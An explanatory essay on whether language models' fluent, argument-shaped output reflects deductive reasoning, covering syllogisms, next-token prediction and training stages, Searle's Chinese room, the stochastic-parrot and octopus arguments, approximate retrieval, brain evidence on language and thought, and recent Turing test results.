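# Whether the fluency of language models can be told apart from deductive, rational thought

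## What the question asks and how a language model answers

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Its behaviour comes from numerical weights tuned on examples, not from rules written by a programmer. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. They produce fluent essays, proofs and advice, often laid out as reasoning, with premises, a "therefore" and a conclusion. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about whether anything like deductive thought produces this text. Test results have not settled the matter, partly because they are uneven. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of what AI systems can do and what risks they pose, calls their capabilities "jagged", meaning that the same systems excel on difficult benchmarks and fail at some basic tasks.

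### Two arguments

Here is a short argument about whales.

> All mammals can fly. Whales are mammals. So whales can fly.

And here is one about dogs.

> All dogs are animals. Some animals are black. So some dogs are black.

Most people reject the argument about whales and accept the one about dogs, but only the whale argument is valid. If all mammals could fly, and whales are mammals, then whales would have to fly. The first premise is false, but the conclusion follows. In the dog argument, the premises are that all dogs are animals and that some animals are black, and the conclusion is that some dogs are black. All three statements are true, but the conclusion does not follow, because the premises don't establish that any of the black animals are dogs. If we replace "black" with "feathered", the form is the same and the premises are still true, but the conclusion that some dogs are feathered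 is false.

Deduction means drawing a conclusion that must be true if the premises are true. An argument is valid if its form guarantees this, so the whale argument is valid and the dog argument is not. Plausibility is how well a statement fits what people already believe about the world, regardless of the argument for it. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) distinguish validity from plausibility in much the same way in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*. For their experiments, they classify a statement as either plausible or implausible depending on whether it is true in the actual world, which is convenient, though belief comes in degrees.

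Many arguments can't show whether someone is judging validity or plausibility, because both tests give the same answer. "All birds have feathers; robins are birds; so robins have feathers" will satisfy both a reader who checks the form and one who only asks whether robins have feathers. The example comes from *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025), which sorted 160 syllogisms (arguments with two premises and a conclusion) by whether logic and intuition agree. They agreed in 82 and conflicted in 78, including one nearly identical to the whale argument in which all mammals walk. The conflicting syllogisms provide most of the information about which test a reader is using.

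A system trained to predict likely text could easily confuse validity with plausibility. Writers mention black dogs far more often than flying whales, and they argue mostly for things they believe. In ordinary prose, the sentence after "therefore" thus tends to be both supported and believable, so a system that learns only from text sees few examples where a conclusion is one but not the other. It could predict many conclusions from plausibility alone. This is a reason to expect the confusion, but it doesn't prove that it happens. People are also prone to it, and psychologists call the influence of a conclusion's plausibility on judgements of validity a content effect.

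### From prompt to answer

Suppose a user types "All mammals can fly. Whales are mammals. So whales can" and leaves the model to finish. Software cuts the text into tokens, the words or parts of words that a language model reads and writes, all from a fixed vocabulary. The network turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through many layers. At each layer a mechanism called attention updates a token's numbers with information from other tokens, weighted by relevance. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, a survey of the philosophical disputes, illustrate this with the sentence "The student chose the class because it was easy", where attention lets the model connect "it" with "class". Out of the last layer comes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, given all the tokens so far:

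P(token_i | token_1, token_2, …, token_{i−1})

This is next-token prediction. In the whale prompt, "fly" would complete the deduction, while "swim" would fit nearly everything written about whales. Suppose, for illustration, that the model gives "fly" a probability of 0.7 and "swim" 0.2. Separate software then picks one token. It can always take the most probable one (greedy decoding) or draw one at random according to the probabilities (sampling). Sampling would produce "swim" about one time in five. The software adds the chosen token to the end of the text and runs the longer text through the network again, repeating this until the answer is complete.

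Because sampling is random, a model can answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time. A single success or failure is weak evidence of what the model can do, so researchers report success rates. Pass@1 is the share of problems a model solves in one attempt, and pass@k is usually the share it solves at least once in k attempts.

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) explains that during training, the model gets the true next token after each guess, however bad the guess was. In use, the model continues from its own guesses instead, so a stray "swim" stays in the text and the model bases all its later predictions on text that includes it.

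### What each stage of training adds

Training starts from random weights. In the opening stage, pretraining, developers run trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code through the network and adjust the weights to increase this sum:

L = Σ_i log P(u_i | u_{i−k}, …, u_{i−1}; Θ)

Here u_i is the token that came next in the text, k is the number of earlier tokens the model can use, and Θ stands for the weights. If the model gave the actual token a probability of 0.5, that position contributes about −0.7 to the sum; at 0.01 it contributes −4.6. The sum is therefore higher when the weights make the writer's actual choices more likely. The formula has no term for truth or validity, so they matter only as far as they help to predict what somebody wrote.

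Reasoning may help a good deal with prediction, though, since the surest way to predict the last line of a worked sum is to do the sum. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a model which learned by predicting tokens can only predict tokens, and so cannot reason. In their view, this inference treats the objective that shaped a system as a full description of what the system does, and it overlooks the later stages of training. That seems right, but it only removes a quick argument against reasoning in models, without providing evidence that they do reason. Millière and Buckner conclude that researchers must study the trained models themselves.

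Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text well but is otherwise hard to use. Given a question about the capital of France, it may continue with a question about the capital of Spain, because quizzes often list one question after another. Developers then fine-tune the model on sample prompts paired with good responses so that it answers questions.

Developers then train the model on human preferences. In the best-known version, people compare answers, and a separate network (the reward model) learns to predict which answer they would prefer. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system by rewarding some outputs and penalising others, then shifts the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. This stage makes models more helpful and better at following instructions, and developers also use it to reduce falsehoods and hate speech. Its effect on deduction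 is less clear, because the reward depends on what people like, and a rater fooled by the dog argument would favour it.

Reinforcement learning on checkable problems replaces the human judge with a program. The program might compare a sum with the known answer, run tests on code, or check a formal proof step by step, as the proof assistant Lean does. In a common method, the model writes several answers to one problem, the checker marks each right or wrong, and training makes the answers that did better than the rest of the group more likely. A checker for arguments would mark the argument about dogs wrong, however agreeable its conclusion. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on these methods, writes that fine-tuning teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste, and checkable rewards teach judgement.

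Researchers dispute how much this last stage adds, and Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this unusually directly in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*. They took a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Base, and a version of it that they had trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics. On 120 problems from the AIME, a hard American school competition, the training raised pass@1 from 10.0 to 19.3 per cent. They then had the base model write the answers, but substituted the trained model's most probable token wherever it differed from the base model's. These substitutions, at about 4 per cent of positions, recovered 90.5 per cent of the gain. Just making the base model begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, recovered 35 per cent.

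This could mean that the base model already had most of the skill and needed steering at only a few points. Another of their results fits that reading. Over 256 attempts per problem, the mixture solved 67.5 per cent of the problems and the trained model only 61.4 per cent, as if training had made the model more reliable but less varied. However, the borrowed tokens influenced far more than 4 per cent of the text, because each one affects everything the base model writes after it. The mixed answers averaged 6,217 tokens, against 3,248 for the base model alone. The model, with four billion weights, is also much smaller than the leading systems. Zhang and colleagues say it is still an open question whether such training creates new abilities or brings out existing ones.

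A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained further, usually by reinforcement learning of this kind, to write a chain of thought before answering. The chain of thought is text that works through intermediate steps, such as restating the premises, trying an approach, checking it and starting again. The model produces these tokens by the same cycle as any others, and because each one goes back in as input, a long chain lets the model do more computation on a problem than a single pass through the network would. Automatic checking is one reason reinforcement learning became central to these systems from 2024 onwards, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). In 2025 reasoning models solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at the level of a human gold medallist.

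The name "reasoning model" should not decide the question, because it describes a training method and a format. The reward in that training commonly depends on the final answer alone, and *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) found that this is not enough to make the written steps matter to the answer.

### Performance and competence

Cognitive scientists distinguish performance, what a system does on a test, from competence, the underlying ability the test is meant to reveal. The distinction goes back to the linguist Noam Chomsky. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, illustrate it with a student who passes by cheating, without knowing the subject, and another who knows it but fails from anxiety.

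Language models can also get the right answers without reasoning logically. The test questions, or similar ones, may have been in the training text, or a surface pattern may happen to match the right answers, as plausibility matches validity in the robin argument. A perfect score on such arguments therefore doesn't show whether a model is using logic. A better test uses questions where the shortcut and the logical rule give different answers, or removes the shortcut. The syllogism study removed it by rewriting its arguments with invented words, so that calculators and machines became "blargs" and "zimons", about which nobody has beliefs.

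The anxious student, who fails despite being competent, matters just as much, and Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers on language models mostly overlook this case. A model might distinguish valid from invalid arguments well and still fail because of a question's misleading wording or a limit on the answer's length. Failure on one version of a task is evidence against competence, sometimes strong evidence, but it needs the same scrutiny as success. However, if a defender attributes every failure to performance rather than competence, no test could refute the claim that the model is competent.

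### Three senses of "distinguished"

The question may be whether a reader or a checking program could tell fluency from rational thought using only the text. In that case, it doesn't matter who wrote the text. The whale argument is valid whether it comes from a person, a chatbot or a parrot, and anyone can find the gap in the dog argument without knowing its origin.

The question may instead be about the process that produces the text. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds an intelligent conversation by looking up every reply in a huge table of possible exchanges. Its output could match a thoughtful person's word for word, though the machine only searches the table. Millière and Buckner point out that language models are not such tables, since they produce text that is absent from their training data and can memorise only so much. Still, the example shows that very different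 processes can produce identical words. A model that has learned to put "cat" after "Curiosity killed the" relies on an association between particular words. A content-independent computation works the same way whatever its inputs are about. It concludes "Q" from "if P then Q" and "P", whether P concerns whales or tax. Researchers cannot tell which of these produced the conclusion "so whales can fly" just by reading it, so they have to vary the problem or look inside the network.

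The question may instead concern the standing of whoever produced the argument. Some philosophers hold that inference requires a subject who has beliefs and who draws a conclusion because the premises seem to them to support it. The best-known version of this requirement is Paul Boghossian's taking condition. A proof assistant applies rules of logic without regard to content, more strictly than any mathematician, but hardly anyone thinks it believes its theorems. It would therefore count as reasoning if judged by its process, but not if judged by its standing. So two people can agree on every test result and every fact about the network and still disagree about whether a language model reasons.

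There are four main views based on these senses: that language models only imitate reasoning, that reasoning should be judged by performance, that it should be judged by how the answer is produced, and that inference requires a thinker who has reasons. They disagree on five questions. Do a model's answers depend on a problem's form or on how familiar the problem is? What do AI proofs of open mathematical problems show? What happens when a model's goals conflict? Is the written chain of thought the reasoning itself? And what have researchers found inside the networks?

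## The view that language models only imitate reasoning

On this view, a language model writes text that looks like reasoning because it learned from people who reasoned, but it does not reason itself. Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) give a recent version in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* They write that a model asked who first walked on the Moon answers "Neil Armstrong" because those words most commonly follow such a question in its training text. A model trained only on astrology would give astrologically plausible answers in the same way. They accept that a model often does better when told to think step by step, but they don't attribute this to deduction. On their account, worked steps and correct solutions tend to occur together in the training text, so a prompt that brings out the steps also makes a correct solution more likely.

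Floridi and colleagues are mainly interested in abduction, which means inferring an explanation from evidence, as when someone sees a wet lawn and supposes that it rained. They think that models produce candidate explanations but don't check them against the world, as a careful person would.

In conversation, people usually shorten this view to "it only predicts the next word". They may mean any of four different arguments, which concern computer programs in general, learning from text alone, the behaviour of trained models on unfamiliar problems, and the human brain.

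### The Chinese room

*Minds, Brains, and Programs*, by the philosopher John Searle (1980), discusses programs that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. The story leaves out whether he ate the hamburger, but a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale could answer "no" because it contained a "script" of what usually happens in restaurants. Some researchers concluded that the program literally understood the story. Searle disputed this position, which he called strong AI, but did not object to the weaker idea that computers are useful for studying the mind.

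Searle imagines himself locked in a room. He knows no Chinese. People outside pass him three batches of Chinese symbols, with rules in English for matching the symbols by shape. Unknown to him, the batches are a script, a story and some questions, and the symbols he passes back are answers. Eventually he follows the rules so well that nobody outside could tell his answers from a native speaker's. He also answers questions in English about English stories. Both sets of answers look equally good from the outside, but he understands only the English stories. Since he has everything the program could give a computer, Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding.

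The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* summarizes the core of John Searle's argument. If strong AI is true, then there is a program for Chinese that would make anything running it understand Chinese. Searle could run the program without coming to understand Chinese. Therefore, strong AI is false. The argument is valid, so a critic has to dispute a premise.

Many critics of Searle give the systems reply, which holds that the man is only one component, like a computer's processor, and that the understanding belongs to the whole system of man, rule book, scrap paper and stored symbols. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and symbols, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know the Chinese word for "hamburger". He also considers the idea that his head would then hold two subsystems,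 one for each language. He replies that the English one knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" comes before "squoggle squoggle". He adds that if a program with suitable inputs and outputs were enough for understanding, his stomach might understand things too, because digestion can also be described as information processing.

Memorising the rules doesn't fully answer the critics, however. The philosopher David Cole, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, suggests asking the room in Chinese how tall it is or what it had for breakfast. The answers would not be Searle's, and they would not draw on his memories or opinions. So if running the program created any understanding, it would belong to someone other than Searle, and his sincere report that he understands nothing would not be evidence against it.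 Cole accepts the second premise, that Searle would not come to understand Chinese, but objects to the first, because a supporter of strong AI need only claim that running the program creates understanding, not that whatever runs the program understands. This seems a good objection, but it shows only that there might be understanding in the room, and Searle can fairly ask for a reason to think there is.

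A language model uses weights instead of the script in Schank's program, but this makes little difference to Searle's argument. Running a model consists of arithmetic, which a person could do by hand with enough paper and time. Searle considered something similar in 1980, a program that simulates every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. He imagined a man carrying out the simulation by turning valves on water pipes, and argued that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese. He also thought that giving the system a camera wouldn't help, because the man inside would just receive more symbols. Searle accepts that machines can think, since he regards brains as machines. He thinks brains produce understanding through their physical and chemical powers, which a program doesn't have merely by being a program.

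Searle's Chinese room argument is about meaning, but the validity of a deduction depends on its form. The man in the room could therefore follow rules for Chinese syllogisms and never draw an invalid conclusion. He could correctly derive the Chinese for "whales can fly" without having any thought about whales. If Searle is right, a language model doesn't think, but that is no reason to expect bad arguments from it or to deny that it computes by rules of logic.

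### The octopus and the parrot

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller extended the argument from programs to training data. They imagine two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus that has never seen the islands taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the islanders. When the other islander describes a coconut catapult she has built, the octopus can reply convincingly with something like "great job". Then a bear attacks her, and she asks how to defend herself with some sticks. The octopus has never connected "bear" or "stick" with anything but other signals, so it has no useful advice.

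Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate with them, which is usually about something outside language. The octopus in their thought experiment receives only the expressions, or form. They argue that no system can learn this relation from form alone, however much it receives, just as nobody could learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese.

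Current chatbots give sensible advice about defending yourself from a bear with sticks. This counts against using the octopus to predict what models won't be able to do, since they are trained on far more than the small talk of two islanders. It doesn't refute the claim about meaning, because Bender and Koller can reply that people who knew about bears wrote the advice.

A year later, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) added an explanation of why the output looks meaningful in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper mostly about the harms of ever larger models, such as environmental costs and bias. They point out that readers always picture the person behind a text, including that person's beliefs and intentions, even when there is no such person. Readers therefore supply part of the coherence they find in a model's text. They describe the model as "haphazardly stitching together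 sequences of linguistic forms" according to probabilities and without reference to meaning, and call such a system a stochastic parrot, where "stochastic" means involving chance. Some test results also supported their view. When researchers removed accidental cues from tests of language understanding, they found that models had been relying on those cues.

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023), the philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the linguist Tal Linzen deny that models receive only form. They compare two ways the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" might appear. Ants might happen to trace it in the sand, or Luke, who is taking a logic class, might text it to someone after reading one short, mistaken article. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, since it was Kurt Gödel who proved incompleteness.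 Luke has never met Peano, and his only substantial belief about him is true of Gödel instead. The name still refers to Peano when Luke uses it, because he picked it up from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano.

Philosophers call this account "externalism" because it holds that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. In Hilary Putnam's example, people who can't tell an elm from a beech still refer to elms when they say "elm". Mandelkern and Linzen argue that the words in a model's training text have histories of this kind, and that these histories may be enough for the model's own words to refer, even though the model has no access to them. They don't claim to have proved this. They think it depends on whether a model belongs to the linguistic community in the relevant sense, and they find the usual reasons for excluding models unconvincing. One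 such reason is that Saul Kripke, who developed the theory, required a speaker to intend to use a name as others had used it. Millière and Buckner report that it is unclear whether a model can intend anything, though some philosophers would drop the requirement.

This reply answers the comparison with ants, but it gives little support to the claim that language models reason. The words in a printed logic textbook also refer to things because of the people who wrote them, and a textbook doesn't reason. Mandelkern and Linzen ask only whether a model's words refer, and they leave open whether the model itself refers to anything.

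In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) favour conceptual role theory, in which a concept's meaning comes from its relations to other concepts. They reject the idea that meaning has to come from reference. "Perpetual motion machine" is meaningful, for example, though no such machine has ever existed, and nobody learns "prime number" by looking at one. Text contains a great deal of evidence about how concepts relate, so a model could learn much of their meaning from it. They add that the only way to tell whether a model has done so is to examine how its internal states relate to each other, and that its architecture, data and training objective are not enough to go on.

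Conceptual role theory has its own difficulties. If a concept's meaning depends on all its connections, then changing one belief could change the meaning of every concept. Ned Block's early version also required links to perception and action, which text-only models lack. Millière and Buckner think it unclear whether correlations learned from text amount to the inferential relations the theory requires or merely simulate them.

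If knowing what "whale" means is partly a matter of inferring "mammal" from it, then nobody can establish that a model grasps meanings before asking whether it reasons, because both questions need the same evidence. Researchers disagree about whether models can understand language. In a 2022 survey cited by van Duijn and colleagues, about half of the language-processing researchers asked thought that a model trained only on text could do so in some non-trivial sense.

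### Approximate retrieval

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University and a former president of the main American association for AI research, argues that language models answer problems by approximate retrieval, meaning that they loosely recall and recombine training examples. Interviewed in 2026 for Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, he placed this between pattern matching and reasoning, though closer to pattern matching. On this view, a model may produce text that nobody has written before, so it isn't copying, but it doesn't work out the answer by applying a general method either.

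Kambhampati thinks that reasoning models, whose written steps may seem to refute this view, are language models with more specific training and "no extra magic". He argues that describing each step of a solution in advance is harder than guessing the solution, so it would be odd if models could guess it only by describing the steps first. He compares the chain of thought to mumbling to yourself to jog your memory, where the words hardly matter as long as they help you recall something useful. The extra tokens change the text from which a model predicts, and may make a good answer more probable whether or not they state a sound argument. His main evidence for this is his laboratory's experiments with incorrect and irrelevant steps.

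When OpenAI announced in May 2026 that a general-purpose reasoning model had solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics, Kambhampati accepted the result and told Quanta Magazine that "we are in wondrous times". He doesn't deny that reasoning models improve on earlier ones. He attributes this partly to the ordinary software that often surrounds them and checks their output, as the proof assistant Lean does in Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus. For models working alone, he points to training on problems whose answers a program can check. Such training supplies many examples of successful steps, which a model can stitch together without having learned the general method behind them.

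He would therefore expect models to improve fastest in mathematics and programming, where automatic checking is easy, and they have. This is weak support, because anyone who thinks the same training teaches models to reason would expect the same thing. His idea of an inference horizon separates the two views better. He thinks a model can follow a procedure for about as many steps as its training prepared it for and then fails, even though the procedure hasn't changed. Someone who has learned long multiplication may make mistakes with longer numbers, but doesn't suddenly lose the method at nine digits.

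As models have improved, they have become able to reason through longer problems. Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, told Quanta Magazine that a 2025 study by Apple researchers, in which reasoning models collapsed on longer puzzles, reflected a quirk in the training of models that are now obsolete. He said that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem. Bubeck also rejected the suggestion that outside software explained the unit distance proof. He said that the model reasoned as a person would, and that people don't use Lean when they reason. He referred sceptics to the published chain of thought, though OpenAI released only a rewritten summary of it.

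Kambhampati can attribute models' expanding abilities to a growing stock of examples, and he may well be right some of the time. But he then has to apply the word "approximate" more and more broadly. If a model can combine familiar steps into a proof that no mathematician had found, he needs to set a limit on how loose recall can be and still count as recall. Millière and Buckner describe a more exact version of this scepticism. The sceptic expects models to do well at interpolation, which means handling cases well covered by similar training examples, and badly at extrapolation, which means handling cases with few or none. This prediction is clear, but testing it requires a standard of similarity, and outsiders rarely know what was in the training data.

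### Language and thought in the brain

Fluent speech normally comes from someone who is thinking, so people treat it as a sign of thought. Evidence from neuroscience suggests that language and thought are largely separate in people. But many people once believed they were the same thing, the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell recalled in an interview for *Brainwaves*, WBUR's radio series about the brain. If that were true, a system that had mastered language would also have mastered thought.

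Some of this evidence comes from aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. People with global aphasia can hardly speak or understand even simple sentences, yet some can still do arithmetic, solve logic problems, play chess and work out what somebody else is thinking. Rosemary Varley and colleagues (2005), in *Agrammatic but numerate*, studied three men whose aphasia had severely damaged their grammar. The men could still solve sums with brackets, in which the order of the operations depends on the structure of the expression, much as the meaning of a sentence depends on its grammar.

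Brain imaging also suggests that language and reasoning rely on different parts of the brain. The neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko and her colleagues locate each volunteer's language areas by comparing brain activity while the person reads sentences with activity while they read lists of invented words. They then give the same person other tasks in the scanner. The language areas respond strongly to almost any sentence but little, if at all, to arithmetic or to tasks that load working memory. Difficult problems of many kinds activate a different network, in the frontal and parietal lobes. *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (2024), by Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson, reviews this work and also describes people who speak fluently but have serious difficulty with reasoning.

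Kyle Mahowald, Anna Ivanova and colleagues, including Fedorenko, applied the distinction to AI in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2024). They used "formal linguistic competence" to mean knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, such as knowing that "the keys to the cabinet" takes "are", not "is", despite the singular noun just before the verb. Functional linguistic competence, the ability to use language to do things in the world, draws on reasoning, factual knowledge, keeping track of a situation and understanding other people. They judged that models had become very good at formal competence but remained uneven at functional competence. They warned against assuming that a system good at language must be good at thought, or that one bad at thought must be bad at language.

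The evidence for formal competence is strong. Millière and Buckner describe an experiment with models trained only on text in which each subject was right next to its verb. The models still made verbs agree with their subjects in new sentences where many words separated the two. If Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues are right, such a model has learned something real about English, so calling it a parrot understates even its ability with language.

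The brain evidence shows that fluency and reasoning can occur separately, so fluent text alone is poor evidence of reasoning. But it can't show that a language model doesn't think. A network that learns from text might still develop separate mechanisms for fluency and reasoning, since the text it has to predict includes proofs, plans and arguments. Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues didn't rule this out. They wrote that functional competence often seemed to need specialised further training or additional modules, and reasoning models have since had a lot of specialised further training.

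Two of the researchers behind this work have also taken positions on meaning that fit badly with a flat claim that models only imitate reasoning. Piantadosi, who reviewed the brain evidence with Fedorenko, also defends the conceptual role theory of meaning with Hill. In 2024, Mahowald and the philosopher Harvey Lederman argued that a model's words inherit meaning from human text, much as the contents of a library do. As Millière and Buckner report, Lederman and Mahowald noticed that models also seem to invent names for new things, which inheritance can't explain. They suggested that if beliefs and intentions give the most workable explanation of what a model does, then it can be said to have them.

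### "It only predicts the next word"

As Mitchell told WBUR, people predict words too, but they also "have a lot more going on" in their brains. The word "only" in the slogan therefore needs justification, and inferring it from the training objective is the redescription fallacy again. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, but that doesn't mean an eye's only function is reproduction.

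One objection to the account given by Floridi and colleagues is that some prompts have no common continuation to reproduce. "Neil Armstrong" may well be the most common continuation of a question about the Moon, but a prompt asking for the product of two long numbers that nobody has ever multiplied in writing has no such continuation. The likeliest continuation, if the writer was careful, is the correct product, but calling it "likely" doesn't explain how a model might find it. Chance doesn't settle whether models only imitate reasoning either, since greedy decoding involves none. Floridi and colleagues still count greedy decoding as effectively stochastic, partly because training starts from random weights. By that standard, an addition program found by random search would be stochastic too, even if it never got a sum wrong.

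The argument from form is a little stronger, because it rests on what the training data leave out. Millière and Buckner agree that data and objective can limit what a model can learn. Bender, Gebru and colleagues went further, inferring that a language model's text can't rest on any model of the world or of the reader's mind, since the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Because that claim is about the trained network, researchers can only establish it by examining trained networks. Models are also no longer trained only to predict text, and some philosophers argue that rewarding factual accuracy can give a model's internal states the function of representing the world. The octopus thought experiment is still a good reason to ask where a model's meanings could come from, but it doesn't establish that there are none.

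The separation of language from thought in the brain survives completely, but as a warning against trusting fluency, which both sides can accept.

Searle's argument is unaffected because it doesn't depend on training. It would apply equally to a program written by hand. For the same reason, no test result could count against it. Searle could accept that a model solved every altered puzzle, proved every theorem it was given, and applied the rules of logic inside its network, and still say that it understands nothing. That doesn't make him wrong, but his argument can't help distinguish a model that argues well from one that argues badly.

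Kambhampati's argument also survives, because it describes how trained models behave, though he sometimes relies on how they were trained. Unlike Searle's argument, his could be shown to be wrong by how models perform. If approximate retrieval is correct, a model should do worse when a familiar problem is reworded so that the usual answer no longer fits. It should also follow a procedure less reliably as the number of steps grows, even when it has room to write them all down. If the best models stop failing in these ways, he will have to give up the theory or define "retrieval" so broadly that it no longer differs from reasoning.

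## The view that performance is what counts

Kambhampati treats a model's successes and failures as clues to how it produces its answers. Others think, in line with an idea much older than computers, that performance is enough to settle whether a system reasons. If a system reliably does what reasoning does, across a wide enough range of problems, they see no good reason to deny that it reasons.

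### Descartes and Turing

In the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), René Descartes proposed two tests for telling a real person from a machine built to look and act like one. The first was conversation. He thought a machine might utter words but could never "give an appropriately meaningful answer to whatever is said in its presence", as even the dullest person can. The second was range of ability. A machine might do some things as well as people or better, but it would fail at others, because each of its parts suits only a particular job, whereas people can apply reason to anything. Descartes didn't discuss what would follow if a machine passed, since he thought this was practically impossible.

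In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game. *Understanding Is a Process*, an article on testing language systems, says he did this partly because thinking is hard to define. In the game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is which. Turing argued that if interrogators couldn't tell, they would have no grounds for calling the person intelligent but not the machine. We can't observe other people's thoughts, and we judge that they think from how they talk and act.

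Someone who agrees with Turing might mean that performance is good but fallible evidence of reasoning, as a fever is of infection. Or they might make the bolder claim that reasoning is nothing more than performing well enough, so that anything that does so is reasoning. Block's lookup table is a problem for the bolder claim, because it would also perform well but doesn't seem to reason.

### Turing tests since 2025

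In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), Jones and Bergen describe experiments they first reported in 2025. They recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers. In each game, a judge had five minutes to exchange messages with a person and an AI system side by side, and then chose the one that seemed human. Some models received only a short instruction to convince the judge, with background such as recent news. Others were also told to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. To check that the judges could spot a weak opponent, Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple hand-written rules. They later ran 15-minute games with 205 new participants.

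| System | Persona | Minutes | Judged to be the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | yes | 5 | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | yes | 5 | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | no | 5 | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | no | 5 | 36% |
| ELIZA | none | 5 | 23% |
| GPT-4o | no | 5 | 21% |
| GPT-5 | yes | 15 | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | yes | 15 | 56% |
| ELIZA | none | 15 | 17% |

If judges couldn't tell a machine from a person, they would pick the machine as the human about half the time. They picked GPT-4.5 more often than that when it was given a persona, so its writing matched their idea of how people write more closely than the real people's writing did.

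The judges made small talk in 61 per cent of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. One of the more reliable signs that a witness was human was not knowing something that any AI should know. Judges might therefore recognise a model as an AI because it judged every syllogism correctly. Jones and Bergen suggest that the test measures humanlikeness and not intelligence directly. This seems right, and it makes the pass rates poor evidence of whether a model can reason deductively.

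Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail in Finnish, which is scarcer than English in training data and has an everyday form quite unlike the formal one. The model passed, with 17 final verdicts right, 16 wrong and three undecided in 36 games lasting 30 to 100 minutes. When judges relied on style, they were wrong more often than right. They most often relied on colloquial Finnish, which they took as a sign of a person. Segersven and Henttonen interpret a pass as credible membership of a particular social world, which they say takes more competence than critics like Searle allow.

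Models don't pass every version of the Turing test. In the spoken test in *Human or Machine?* (2026), listeners judged the best system human 38 per cent of the time in English, compared with 87 per cent for human speakers. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), where people and several AI agents chatted in groups, the people distinguished agents from humans with 72 per cent accuracy.

A pass can also mean either that the machine's text matches human text or that the judges miss the difference, as Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond pass or fail*. They collected answers by people and by GPT-5 to questions about short stories involving things such as deception and irony. A simple statistical model told the two apart with 92.5 per cent accuracy, using features such as punctuation and typing errors. Human judges did only somewhat better than guessing, while GPT-5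 did far better as a judge. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) gave automated judges the transcripts from Jones and Bergen's five-minute games. GPTZero, a commercial detector, picked out the conversation between two humans 89 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for the original judges on the same games.

Software can often distinguish a model's text from a person's when people can't, but it relies largely on surface features, which have little to do with reasoning. For example, a misplaced comma may reveal a human author without making the argument any better or worse.

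### From answering to believing

The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever (2025) start from ordinary conversation, in which nobody is trying to fool a judge. Millière and Buckner summarise their argument. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether whales are mammals and it replies that they are. People will say that it answered the question, and they will mean this literally. They are generally reliable at recognising answers, so they have good initial justification for saying so. But answering this question requires understanding it, believing something about whales and intending to convey that belief. Cappelen and Dever hold that mental states come as a package, so whatever justifies us in saying that the model answered also justifies us in saying that it has the beliefs and intentions.

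If someone has good reason to doubt that a model has beliefs, Cappelen and Dever's argument also gives them reason to doubt that it literally answered. Millière and Buckner mention one such reason, from Simon Goldstein and Ben Levinstein, who think models have robust internal representations but are less sure that these amount to beliefs. A model's answers can change with the wording of the prompt, which is odd if a stable belief lies behind them. People's reliability at recognizing answers also comes from long experience with other people. They say that a calculator gave the answer, though few would argue that it has beliefs. Cappelen and Dever may have shown where the burden of proof lies, but specific evidence about models could still shift it.

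### Learning by imitation

Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, accept that reasoning models imitate people thinking aloud, but deny that this counts against the models. They define reasoning as the ability to solve problems or produce new information through one's own intellectual capacity, and argue that this can be purely a matter of behaviour. Children learn much of their reasoning by copying others, before they grasp any principles, and adults often use shortcuts that they couldn't justify. A pupil who divides fractions by turning the second one upside down and multiplying may never know why this works, but we would still say that the pupil worked out the answer.

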